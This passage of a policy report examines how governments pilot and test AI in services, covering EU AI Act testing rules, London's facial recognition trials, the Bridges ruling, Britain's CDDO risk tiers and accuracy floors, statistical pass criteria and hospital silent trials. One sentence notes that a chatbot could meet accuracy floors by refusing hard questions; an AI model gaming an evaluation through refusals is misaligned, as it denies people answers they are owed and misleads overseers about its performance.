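| Public record | An entry in the agency's AI inventory, unless the agency has legal grounds to withhold it | Registration in an EU database, normally visible only to regulators unless the provider agrees to publish |

The reversibility rule is the most useful for benefits, because it makes an agency think before the test about how to correct mistakes. If a tool recommends refusing someone's rent support, staff must be able to set that recommendation aside. The rule may still fail to prevent lasting harm, such as an eviction.

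Consent is harder to apply to systems that look for errors or fraud. If Amsterdam had asked applicants whether Smart Check could screen them, those hiding income would have had good reason to refuse, so the pilot would have tested the model mainly on honest people. Applicants who needed money for rent might also have agreed because they feared a refusal would look suspicious, even if the city had promised not to hold it against them.

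The Act lets law enforcement test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards. The police could record whether a system would have identified someone, but they could not arrest the person as a result. This is close to a shadow run, and agencies could use the same approach for welfare fraud.

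The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk AI in full use, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The chapter on real-world testing still applies from 2 August 2026.

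Until December 2027, agencies have a strange incentive to skip testing. An agency that follows the testing rules needs approval, consent and an end date, while one that puts the same tool straight into full use does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. Data protection and discrimination law apply in both cases.

Systems already in use may also remain outside the Act for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports critics' concern that some could remain outside it permanently, because the high-risk rules do not generally apply to older systems. This risk is lower in government, since the Act as passed in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance. But a benefits tool launched in 2026 could make decisions for four years before it has to comply.

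### Facial recognition trials in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of the technology between 2016 and 2019, some in busy shopping areas.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six trials and published an independent review in July 2019. They could analyse 42 of the software's alerts. Officers considered 26 of these credible enough to act on, but lost four of the people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom the software had identified eight correctly and 14 wrongly. About one in five of the 42 alerts was therefore confirmed as correct.

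The police preferred to divide wrong alerts by the total number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations can be right, because a passer-by was very unlikely to trigger a false alert, but a person whom officers stopped was more likely than not to have been misidentified.

The review also questioned whether these were trials in any useful sense, because the police were trying to do research and catch wanted people at the same time. Their research plan focused more on how well the technology worked than on whether it helped policing or how it affected people's rights. The police put up signs about the cameras, but officers could treat anyone who avoided the cameras as suspicious. People could hardly consent freely if refusing might lead to a police stop.

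Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, because no law clearly authorised them. The police called the report negative and unbalanced. In January 2020 they announced that they would start using the technology operationally.

### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police had been trialling a similar system since 2017. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said its cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping that year and again at a protest in March 2018. He sued the force and lost in the High Court in 2019, but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

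The first was privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with a person's private life only "in accordance with the law". That phrase requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary interference. The court held that the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

The second concerned the force's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data and how the police will deal with them. The assessment was legally inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the system did not breach the right to privacy.

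The third was equality. British public bodies must consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the supplier would not disclose details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, and that having an officer check each alert did not remove this duty. It did not find that the software was in fact biased.

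The court rejected the argument that the two uses were disproportionate, because it considered the effect on Bridges small compared with the expected benefits. Under the judgment, a force could still use live facial recognition lawfully if it wrote clearer rules, assessed the privacy risks properly and checked for bias.

Calling the use a trial did not help the police on any of the three points. The cameras scanned real people, so the duties to protect privacy and consider equality applied from the first day. An agency in the same position could not defend itself by saying that the pilot was meant to find out whether the system was biased. Before the pilot, it would have to take reasonable steps to check for bias, for example by testing the software on photographs of volunteers.

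However, although courts can protect people in pilots, they usually act too late for the first people affected. The ruling came more than two and a half years after the cameras first scanned Bridges, and it declared the use unlawful without awarding him money. By the end of 2018 the force had used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Most of the people scanned were not suspected of anything and would not have known they had grounds to sue.

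### How much room does a pilot need?

The best argument for exempting pilots is that agencies can learn some things only by monitoring real use. Several federal technologists who had successfully expanded pilots told Brookings that they had needed a supportive manager who explicitly gave them room to experiment. AI is also changing so quickly that a pilot may be out of date before an agency can expand it. If a test with 50 volunteers needs as much paperwork as a national launch, staff may give up on a useful tool.

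Some existing rules make learning slower. American agencies may need OMB's approval before they survey the public, and getting it can take six to nine months. M-25-21 tells agencies to collect feedback from users, but the approval requirement, which comes from an older law, can delay that feedback until a short pilot is over.

Calling a decision a pilot does not reduce the harm to a household that wrongly loses rent support. Early users may face a greater risk of error than later ones, because the agency knows least about the system at the start. Britain's non-binding reference model therefore puts a gate before even a small managed beta.

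The M-25-21 exemption is also poorly designed for learning, because agencies need testing, monitoring and feedback to find out whether a pilot works. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies without such measures lack ways to check whether their riskiest tools perform well. An agency that uses the full exemption could finish its pilot with little evidence for the decision the pilot was supposed to inform.

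It would make more sense to reduce the paperwork for a small pilot but keep the protections for the people in it. An agency testing a tool on 50 volunteers could write a two-page impact assessment and train its staff in an afternoon. Each volunteer would still need a way to have a wrong decision corrected, which would take little work for 50 people.

OMB could also close much of the gap without banning any pilots. It could require each certification to state the maximum number of people affected, the end date and the question the pilot is meant to answer, and require agencies to publish it. On the end date, the agency would have to stop the system or meet all seven requirements. Six months, the EU's initial limit, is long enough to test a chatbot but may be too short for a benefits tool if appeals take longer than that. The agency could then stop adding cases to the pilot after six months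 and follow the existing ones until it knew how many decisions had been wrong.

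## Setting go/no-go criteria

American agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it, but the White House budget office sets no pass mark. The reference operating model from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office (version 1.0, May 2026) does include pass marks, and they are specific enough to show what a threshold can and cannot settle.

### Is the British model binding?

CDDO describes the model's guidance as "centrally endorsed" and its seven main commitments as mandatory across the public sector. However, the CDDO web page that links to the model, *AI Technology Enablement*, is labelled an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page". The model does not appear to cite any law or spending rule that would oblige a department to follow it. One of its sources, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), is official GOV.UK guidance, but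 that does not make the model official. For now, the model's "mandatory" floors are proposals that a department may adopt.

### Four tiers and their floors

The model assigns each use of AI to a risk tier, from R1 to R4, and sets four floors for each tier.

| | R1, low | R2, medium | R3, high | R4, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Internal searches, low-stakes summaries | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups |
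| Accuracy, at least | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims, at most | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct refusals, at least | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

A team measures accuracy on cases where it already knows the right answer. Unsupported claims are statements with no basis in the system's sources. The correct refusal rate is the share of unsafe or out-of-scope requests that the system declines.

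CDDO describes three bands for each measure. A service may operate in the top band, must make repairs in the middle band and must pause in the lowest band. But CDDO gives only one number per tier, so each service has to decide where the middle band ends. CDDO also doesn't explain how it chose the numbers.

The requirements for moving forward change with each phase. In the pilot, the team has to show that the use is worth pursuing and that it can identify the risks. The team also has to decide what would cause it to stop or redesign the project, and writing down the answer is a first step in setting go/no-go criteria. The managed beta tests whether the service works safely for a limited number of users, and the beta tests it with real users and real data. Before the live phase, the team must show that the service can run safely at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes.

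Seven commitments apply in every tier, except that R1 services do not need the transparency record:

1. A named senior owner and a recorded risk tier.
2. Privacy and equality assessments, signed off before any real user touches the service.
3. A public transparency record, published before the public can use the service.
4. Tested ways to override the AI, appeal against it, work without it and switch it off.
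5. Live monitoring, with thresholds set before launch.
6. Evidence that the service works for disabled people, people with different accents and people with little digital confidence.
7. One file of evidence and a log of decisions.

According to CDDO, anything that falls short of these commitments is an experiment and must stay in a "controlled environment". But the model also says a beta with real users takes place under "controlled conditions", so a team could argue that its trial on real claimants is a controlled experiment. Departments could rule out that argument by applying all seven commitments to any live deployment.

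### How much a score of 90% can prove

Suppose experts mark a chatbot's answers to 1,000 questions and find 900 correct. Another 1,000 questions would probably give a slightly different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95 of every 100 tests. For a score p on n answers, the usual formula is:

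p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, so the chatbot meets the 85% accuracy floor for R2 but not the 92% floor for R3. If the team had marked only 100 answers, the same score would have given an interval of 84% to 96%. That range includes both floors, so the team could not have told whether the chatbot met either one.

CDDO asks for a confidence interval only in R4. In the lower tiers, a team could compare the score alone with the floor, so chance could decide close cases. A tool with a true accuracy of 91% has about a one in seven chance of scoring 92% or more on 1,000 answers, and about a one in three chance on 200.

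A stricter criterion would require the lower end of the interval to reach the floor. To meet a 92% floor on 1,000 answers, a tool would have to score nearly 94%. This protects the public but holds back some good tools. A tool with a true accuracy of 93% would fail about three times in four on 1,000 answers, but only about one time in four on 5,000. An agency that wants a strict criterion without long delays therefore has to have more answers marked.

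The formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian method. They also warn about related questions. A team learns less from ten questions about the same rent rule than from ten about different rules, because a model that misunderstands the rule may get all ten wrong.

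No formula can correct for unrepresentative test cases. Amsterdam's welfare model performed differently on new applications than on old ones, and testing it on more old applications would not have revealed the difference.

### Gaps between groups

Suppose a benefits tool is right for 92% of 200 claimants in one group and 87% of 200 in another. The confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the R3 limit. Even if the tool scored 90% in both groups, the interval would extend almost 6 points each way, and the office could not show that the gap was within 5 points.

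The office would need roughly 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap of this kind. Some comparisons need far more. In simulations for medical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) found that a test would detect a 5-point gap only 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. The test probably needs so many patients because it compares only those who had the condition, who may be a small part of each group.

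CDDO's floor applies to the largest gap between any groups, so a tool can also fail it by chance. If an office compares ten groups of 200 people and the tool is 90% accurate for every group, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 6.5 points between the highest and lowest scores, and the tool would usually fail the R3 floor.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed thresholds because they apply equally to a group of ten people and a group of 10,000. It proposes testing whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. Some groups are too small for any gap to pass that test. For example, if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all refused still needs at least 35 members before the result counts as evidence of discrimination. This method suits an investigator who has to prove unfairness.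 Before launch, the agency should have to show that the tool is fair, so it should record "unknown" for any group too small to test and have staff review that group's cases individually.

Results close to a threshold can also change for trivial reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness checks on the same models under different numerical settings. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval included the 5-point limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

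Many agencies could not run these tests. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that audit for fairness lack complete data on characteristics such as race. The paper also warns that a team can close a gap between groups by making the system worse for everyone, so criteria that limit gaps also need to set a minimum accuracy for each group.

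### Errors that an average hides

If a test of 1,000 answers finds no severe errors, it still cannot rule out a true rate of about three in every 1,000. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no severe errors in 1,000 answers is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. For an office that decides 1,000 claims a week, that could mean three severe errors a week. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of answers tested gives a good approximation of this upper limit. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work in this case because it gives an interval of zero width, as if severe errors were impossible.

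Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The invented benefits tool, which wrongly recommends refusal in four of every 100 claims, would be 96% accurate if it made no other mistakes, enough to pass even the R4 floor. The office therefore needs a separate limit for wrong refusals.

### GOV.UK Chat as an illustration

The Government Digital Service reports that its chatbot is 90% accurate. It reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the app test but has not said whether the 90% comes from that review. If it does, the 95% confidence interval is about 88.4% to 91.6%. The chatbot would pass if classed as R2 (non-binding guidance) and fail if classed as R3 (advice with real consequences). CDDO's examples could support either tier, and the chatbot's official tier does not appear to be public.

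The measures may differ too. The Government Digital Service fails an answer even if its only fault is being incomplete, so the chatbot might exceed 92% on a looser definition. CDDO also published its floors in May 2026, after the Government Digital Service reported the 90% score in March.

The team used AI judges as well as experts to assess answers, which can add another source of error. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that statistical tests on raw scores from AI judges produce too many false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends having people mark a sample of the same answers and using their marks to correct the judge's bias.

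CDDO also sets no minimum for the share of legitimate questions a system must answer, so a chatbot could meet the accuracy minimum by refusing the hard ones.

### Better scores from the same answers

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured how much such choices can matter. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples, and ran the standard set-up five more times unchanged.

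The eight set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Even in repeat runs with nothing changed, 5.4% of questions changed label at least once. Two versions of a benefits office's tool with the same accuracy score could therefore recommend refusing different people.

Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. The standard set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. By CDDO's numbers, this would move the model from just below the R1 floor to well above it. The exclusions were also uneven and removed half of the questions about public lands. Even when all eight set-ups agreed, they could be wrong, and on 191 of the 908 questions their label differed from the human coders' label.

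An agency can fairly exclude disputed cases if it will also exclude them in live use and send them to staff. It then needs to report how many cases it excluded and have enough staff to handle them. Yorke's test of a review rule shows how hard that workload can be to predict. The rule sent an answer to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99, and it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. At those rates, an office with 1,000 claims a week would have between 9 and 410 to review.

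The lowest figure came from a set-up where the model reasoned before answering. The software may have read the confidence score before the model reached its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the label. The experiment covered one task and one model, with no human reviewers, so an agency should not apply its percentages to other systems. It should measure its own review rate before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

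### Why the criteria come first

A team that chooses its exclusions, error definitions and sample size after seeing the results can often get a pass even if everyone acts honestly. Repeated testing also makes a pass more likely. The tool with a true accuracy of 91% has a one in seven chance of passing a single test against a bare 92% threshold, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of five. The criteria should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new cases for each.

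The EU's AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems to use metrics and thresholds defined in advance, as Yorke notes. Under a framework from the British government's testing community, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), teams should document performance targets at the planning stage. Testing ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work, and the final approval is then recorded. Boban describes the framework as a living tool, not a "rigid standard", so departments choose their own targets.

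An agency may have good reasons to change a criterion, for example if experts discover that their answer key was wrong. It should record the reason, get approval from someone outside the project and test the system again on new cases.

### Conditions that no score can offset

If an agency combines its criteria into one score, high accuracy can offset a missing appeal route. Some criteria therefore need to be met regardless of the score. Australia's Robodebt would have been unlawful however well it performed in tests, and Canada's Phoenix could not be reversed because the government had already cut the staff who ran the old system.

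Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose checking five aspects of the institution that will use an AI system:

- **Operations:** whether it has an approval route, trained staff and a workable timetable.
- **Data:** whether it can obtain representative data and share it lawfully.
- **Human oversight:** whether qualified people can review and override the results.
- **Money:** whether funding continues after the pilot.
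- **Regulation:** whether it has settled questions of privacy, consent and appeals.

A weakness in any of these may block deployment, limit it to a pilot or only require monitoring. Legara and colleagues say unresolved legal authority to share data could be a reason to stop, while a shortage of trained operators might justify a small pilot with tighter safeguards.

Legara and colleagues, who are affiliated with a research centre at the Philippine education department, base the framework on two AI projects in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a health referral. The team had data and an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to arrange data collection at additional schools. The other project checks children's reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Reviewers would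 not allow a wider launch until the team had limited who could see the risk scores, guarded against stigmatising labels and arranged where to refer the children.

Legara and colleagues conclude that both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. This is convincing for referrals, because identifying a child who needs help achieves little if nobody can provide it. It is less clear for data, because a model trained on children from too few schools may be inaccurate elsewhere, which is a technical weakness even if slow approvals caused it. Two projects also can't show how common such problems are, and Legara and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

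### Is failing to deploy the commoner mistake?

CDDO argues that the most common failure in departments is "not deploying at all", because nobody is sure what counts as good enough. It hopes written minimum standards will give teams the confidence to proceed, and it would let some R1 and R2 uses go ahead without individual board approval.

This is plausible, but CDDO offers no figures for it. Deployflow's *How UK Public Sector Organisations Are Using AI in 2026*, a supplier's guide, cites an older National Audit Office survey in which only 37% of 89 government bodies had deployed AI. That figure doesn't show how many of the rest had held back a good system. Some may have had no suitable use for AI, or may have tested a tool and rightly rejected it.

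The school projects suggest that written minimum standards would solve only part of the problem. Both teams were waiting for approvals, data or places to refer children, none of which a 92% accuracy target would have provided.

Even if CDDO is right about which failure is more common, the rarer one may do more damage. If ten departments each delay a useful drafting assistant, they lose some staff time. Robodebt alone pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money that many did not owe. The argument for moving faster is therefore strongest in R1 and R2, where errors are easy to correct.

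### Counting the harm of delay

Delay can also hurt the public, and an agency can estimate the harm if it knows how well its present service works. If caseworkers get 85% of claims right, a tool with 91% accuracy would improve the service but fail the R3 floor. If caseworkers get 97% right, a tool with 93% accuracy would pass but make the service worse. CDDO asks pilot teams to compare AI with manual or rules-based alternatives but does not set a pass mark for the comparison.

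For a fair comparison, experienced staff should recheck the tool's and the caseworkers' decisions on the same claims, without knowing which decisions came from the tool. The office should also compare waiting times, because a correct payment helps less if it arrives after an eviction. A tool that performs better than the present service may still not be good enough, because that service may itself discriminate, as Amsterdam's tests of its own caseworkers suggested.

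Suppose that caseworkers in the benefits office decide 1,000 claims a week and wrongly refuse 60 of them, and that the tool would reduce this to 40. Each week of delay would then leave 20 more households wrongly refused support. But the office thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool has a hidden fault, which would raise wrongful refusals to 110 a week. Eight more weeks of testing would reveal the fault, while in live use staff would take 12 weeks to notice it.

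| Launching to everyone now instead of in eight weeks | Tool works as expected | Tool has a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 80% | 20% |
| Change in wrong refusals per week | 20 fewer | 50 more |
| How long the difference lasts | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total change | 160 fewer | 600 more |
| Total multiplied by likelihood | 128 fewer | 120 more |

The two choices are almost equal, so the decision depends on the estimates. If better monitoring exposed the fault in three weeks instead of 12, the expected harm from launching now would fall from 120 wrong refusals to 30. Good monitoring can therefore justify an earlier launch. Starting with 5% of claims would reduce the expected harm to about six wrong refusals even without better monitoring, although the other 95% of claimants would wait longer for any benefit.

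Agencies also need to count both costs and benefits. A British framework published in 2026 helps departments put money values on the benefits of digital projects, for use alongside the Treasury's guide to appraising spending. It covers only benefits, according to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*. An office that used it alone could value faster decisions but leave out the cost of wrong refusals.

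### A one-page gate for the benefits office

The office must pass this gate to move from a shadow run to a limited release on 5% of claims, or 50 a week. The tool is in R3. Experienced caseworkers have rechecked a random sample of 2,000 claims from the shadow run, plus extra claims from smaller groups where needed. The limits on accuracy, gaps between groups and unsupported claims, and the 95% figure for returned claims, follow CDDO's R3 floors. The office chose the other limits. All intervals are 95% intervals.

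| Criterion | Evidence | Proceed only if |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Written opinion from a lawyer outside the project, plus privacy and equality assessments | The exact planned use is lawful |
| Staffing | Staff rota | Trained caseworkers can decide all 1,000 weekly claims without the tool |
| Appeal | Final text of the decision letters | Every letter explains how to get a review by a different caseworker within ten working days |
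| Fallback | One-day rehearsal with the tool off | Staff complete that day's claims |
| Records | Check of 50 trial entries | The log shows every claim the tool handled and what it recommended |
| Accuracy | 2,000 rechecked claims | The lower end of the interval is at least 92%, or about 1,864 correct |
| Wrong refusals | The tool and caseworkers compared on the same claims | The interval rules out an increase of more than one per 100 claims |
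| Severe errors | The same 2,000 claims | The tool never recommends wrongly refusing a household that faces eviction |
| Group gaps | At least 600 claims from each main group | The interval rules out a gap of more than 5 points, and staff have reviewed every error in smaller groups |
| Unsupported claims | The tool's written reasons | The upper end of the interval is no more than 2% |
| Returned claims | Complete and incomplete applications | The tool returns at least 95% of claims it cannot assess, and no more than 10% of those it can |

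The head of housing support makes the decision and publishes the reasons. If the office fails any of the first five criteria, it cannot proceed, whatever the tool's scores. If the tool fails any of the others, the team may repair it and test it once more on new claims. A second failure ends the project. Approval lasts 12 weeks, after which the office must switch the tool off unless it has passed the next gate.

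## What a shadow run can and cannot show

The benefits office's gate depends on 2,000 claims from a shadow run, in which caseworkers don't see the tool's output. Much of the published experience with this method comes from hospitals, which call it a silent trial, a silent evaluation or a shadow trial, as McCradden, London and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025). A shadow run can show how accurate a tool is on this month's cases, but not what happens once staff or the public respond to the output.

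### Setting up the run

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down how long the run will last, how many cases it will cover and what result counts as a pass.
2. Freeze the tool, including the model version, its instructions, the documents it can search and any cut-off scores.
3. Give it each new case, or a random sample, when a caseworker would first receive it and with the same papers.
4. Keep the output away from everyone who handles the case.
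5. Log what went in, what came out, the time, the version and the staff's decision, and include cases the tool failed to process.
6. Ask experienced reviewers to judge the cases where the tool and the staff disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, without knowing who decided what.

The length of a shadow run depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. The benefits office receives 2,000 claims in a fortnight, but a run limited to a fortnight in May would miss April's rent increases. The office would learn more from 2,000 claims drawn from three months. For 1,052 admissions over six months, London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model that predicts how long children will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric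 cardiology* reports the results month by month, so readers can check for a decline.

If the supplier changes the model halfway through the shadow run, the office has tested two tools and may have too few cases to judge either. It should therefore ask for a fixed version in the contract. A tool that sees only finished files also has an easier job than it would in live use, where a caseworker may have to request a missing payslip and wait a week for it.

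The log also shows practical details that an accuracy score leaves out, such as missing data, slow responses and how often the tool would raise an alert, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out. A tool that flags 300 claims a week is of little use to an office that can investigate only 70 a week.

Reviewers need to be blind to the source of each decision because they may trust a colleague more than a machine, or the reverse. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw either suggestions from one of two models or the real clinicians' decisions, without knowing which. The benefits office could remove the names from both decisions and mix agreed cases with disputed ones, so that reviewers do not approve the agreed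 ones without checking them.

### Permission to use real people's data

The people whose claims pass through a shadow run did not ask for it and gain nothing from it directly. In Britain and the EU, a public body needs a legal basis to use their data this way. That basis is usually the body's official duties rather than consent, which claimants can hardly give freely.

Silent trials do not change anyone's care, so hospitals have had fairly light approval processes for them. Managers in Britain's National Health Service approved a silent trial of a chest X-ray system as a service evaluation, and the team anonymised the data, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. In the United States, silent trials typically qualify for expedited ethics review, though reviewers must also decide whether the system is a medical device,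 according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

A benefits office may have no ethics board, and it cannot easily anonymise a file that reviewers must check against payslips and a tenancy agreement. The log is also sensitive because it may record that the system flagged someone as dishonest. The office can still restrict who opens the log and set a date for deleting it.

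Keeping the data inside the agency can also limit the choice of model. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on unemployment claims in Colorado, where every record had to stay in the state agency's secure computing environment. The researchers therefore used open models they could run there instead of the more powerful models that companies host.

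The review will also uncover mistakes by caseworkers, and the office needs a rule for handling them before the review starts. It cannot leave a family without rent support to protect the experiment. If reviewers judge cases within days, the office can reopen a wrong refusal without showing caseworkers what the tool recommended.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the tool and the caseworkers each answer yes or no to 2,000 applications. They agree on 1,800 and disagree on 200. Because there are only two possible answers, one side must be right in every disagreement. Blind reviewers find that the tool was right in 120 disagreements and the caseworkers in 80.

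Reviewers also check a random sample of 180 of the 1,800 agreed cases and find nine wrong decisions. That 5% error rate implies about 90 wrong decisions among all 1,800.

| Type of case | Cases | Tool's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, tool right | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Disagreed, caseworkers right | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Agreed, both wrong (estimate) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Agreed, both right (estimate) | 1,710 | 0 | 0 |
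| Total | 2,000 | 170 (8.5%) | 210 (10.5%) |

Without the check on agreed cases, the office would have counted only 80 errors by the tool and put its accuracy at 96%, enough to meet the strictest floor in CDDO's model. With the check, its estimated accuracy is 91.5%, just below the 92% floor for benefits triage. Yorke's experiment showed that agreement does not prove accuracy. A tool and an office are likely to make the same errors when the tool has learned from the office's past decisions, including its mistakes.

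The shared errors do not affect the comparison, because they add the same number to the tool's total and the caseworkers' total. The tool makes 40 fewer errors than the caseworkers, a difference of two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points.

The tool's own error rate is much less certain. Nine errors in 180 cases are compatible with anything from about 48 to 166 shared errors, so the tool's error rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 12.3%. The office could reasonably conclude that the tool is more accurate than its staff, but not that it meets the 92% floor. Its gate therefore requires reviewers to recheck all 2,000 claims, although that is more than five times the work of reviewing these 380.

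The office still has to count wrong refusals separately, as its gate requires. If 60 of the tool's 80 errors in disputed cases were wrong refusals, compared with 50 of the caseworkers' 120, the tool would be more accurate overall but would wrongly refuse more people.

The reviewers can also be wrong. If everyone in the office misreads the same rule, reviewers from that office will mark the mistake as correct. At least one reviewer should come from outside, perhaps from the body that hears appeals.

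### What silent trials have found in hospitals

Researchers at a children's hospital in Toronto built a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from training. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney with a blockage than to a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

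The model then ran silently on new patients from August to December 2020. A separate team recorded its predictions while the doctors worked as usual. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

The new patients were younger, but giving the model their ages and the side of the affected kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which the software read differently. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. Because the team had found this fix by studying these patients, a fair test required different ones. A second silent trial, on new patients, gave an AUC of about 0.91.

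More tests on the old images would not have revealed the fault, because those images were all in the old format. A benefits tool could fail in the same way if it was tested on clean scans but claimants now send photos from their phones.

The second, more recent example involves language models. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. They measured its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real events or reports false ones. For current side effects, the system scored 0.92 on 263 old notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent run on 884 new notes.

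The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the second also covers judgments about the cause of each event and how certain the doctor was. But with old notes, the system had scored at least 0.92 on those judgments too, so the broader measure probably does not explain most of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to newer note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range of cases.

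*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and also found that strong early results frequently did not last. The evidence is thin and weighted towards radiology, so it cannot show how often a benefits tool would get worse.

The quality of silent trials also varies. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) describes a review, led by the university's researchers, that found no formal guidelines for these trials. Some trials used measures that were not useful to doctors, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. An agency should therefore see the cases, the measures and the pass mark before it accepts a supplier's statement that its product "passed a silent trial".

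### Few government results are public

Outside health services, published shadow runs of government AI are hard to find. Canada is comparing pay calculations from Phoenix and its replacement, but that is a test of payroll software. In 2022, Amsterdam's investigators checked Smart Check's flags without consequences for applicants, but they used old applications.

The Colorado project appears to be the closest published example in benefits, although it also used closed cases, so it was an offline test. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, staff write questions for both. The AI tool drafted these questions. Eight staff worked on 200 past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and six reviewers compared the results blind.

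Staff who used the tool wrote no better questions than staff who did not, and they saved an average of four seconds, which could be due to chance. Yet reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. There were only 90 comparisons, so chance could explain some of the difference, but an agency that looked only at these ratings might have bought the tool.

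The staff working without the tool had also improved on the agency's original questions. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these staff may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual or taken more care because they were in a trial. A shadow run partly avoids this problem because caseworkers do their normal work under normal pressure. They may still be more careful if they know reviewers will check their decisions, so the office should compare their error rate during the run with their earlier rate.

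Other agencies have released less. Social Security Scotland's *AI performance evaluation and system impact*, a reply to a freedom of information request, states that the agency used no formal targets or benchmarks to assess its AI document reader specifically. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses showing bias in a model that scores almost a million requests for benefit advances a year in Britain. Agencies may have run good tests and kept them private, in which case other agencies cannot learn from them.

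### Cases with no known answer

Blind review works when the file contains the answer, for example when payslips show what a claimant earned. It works less well for a tool that looks for fraud or hidden income, because the office learns the truth only about the people it investigates.

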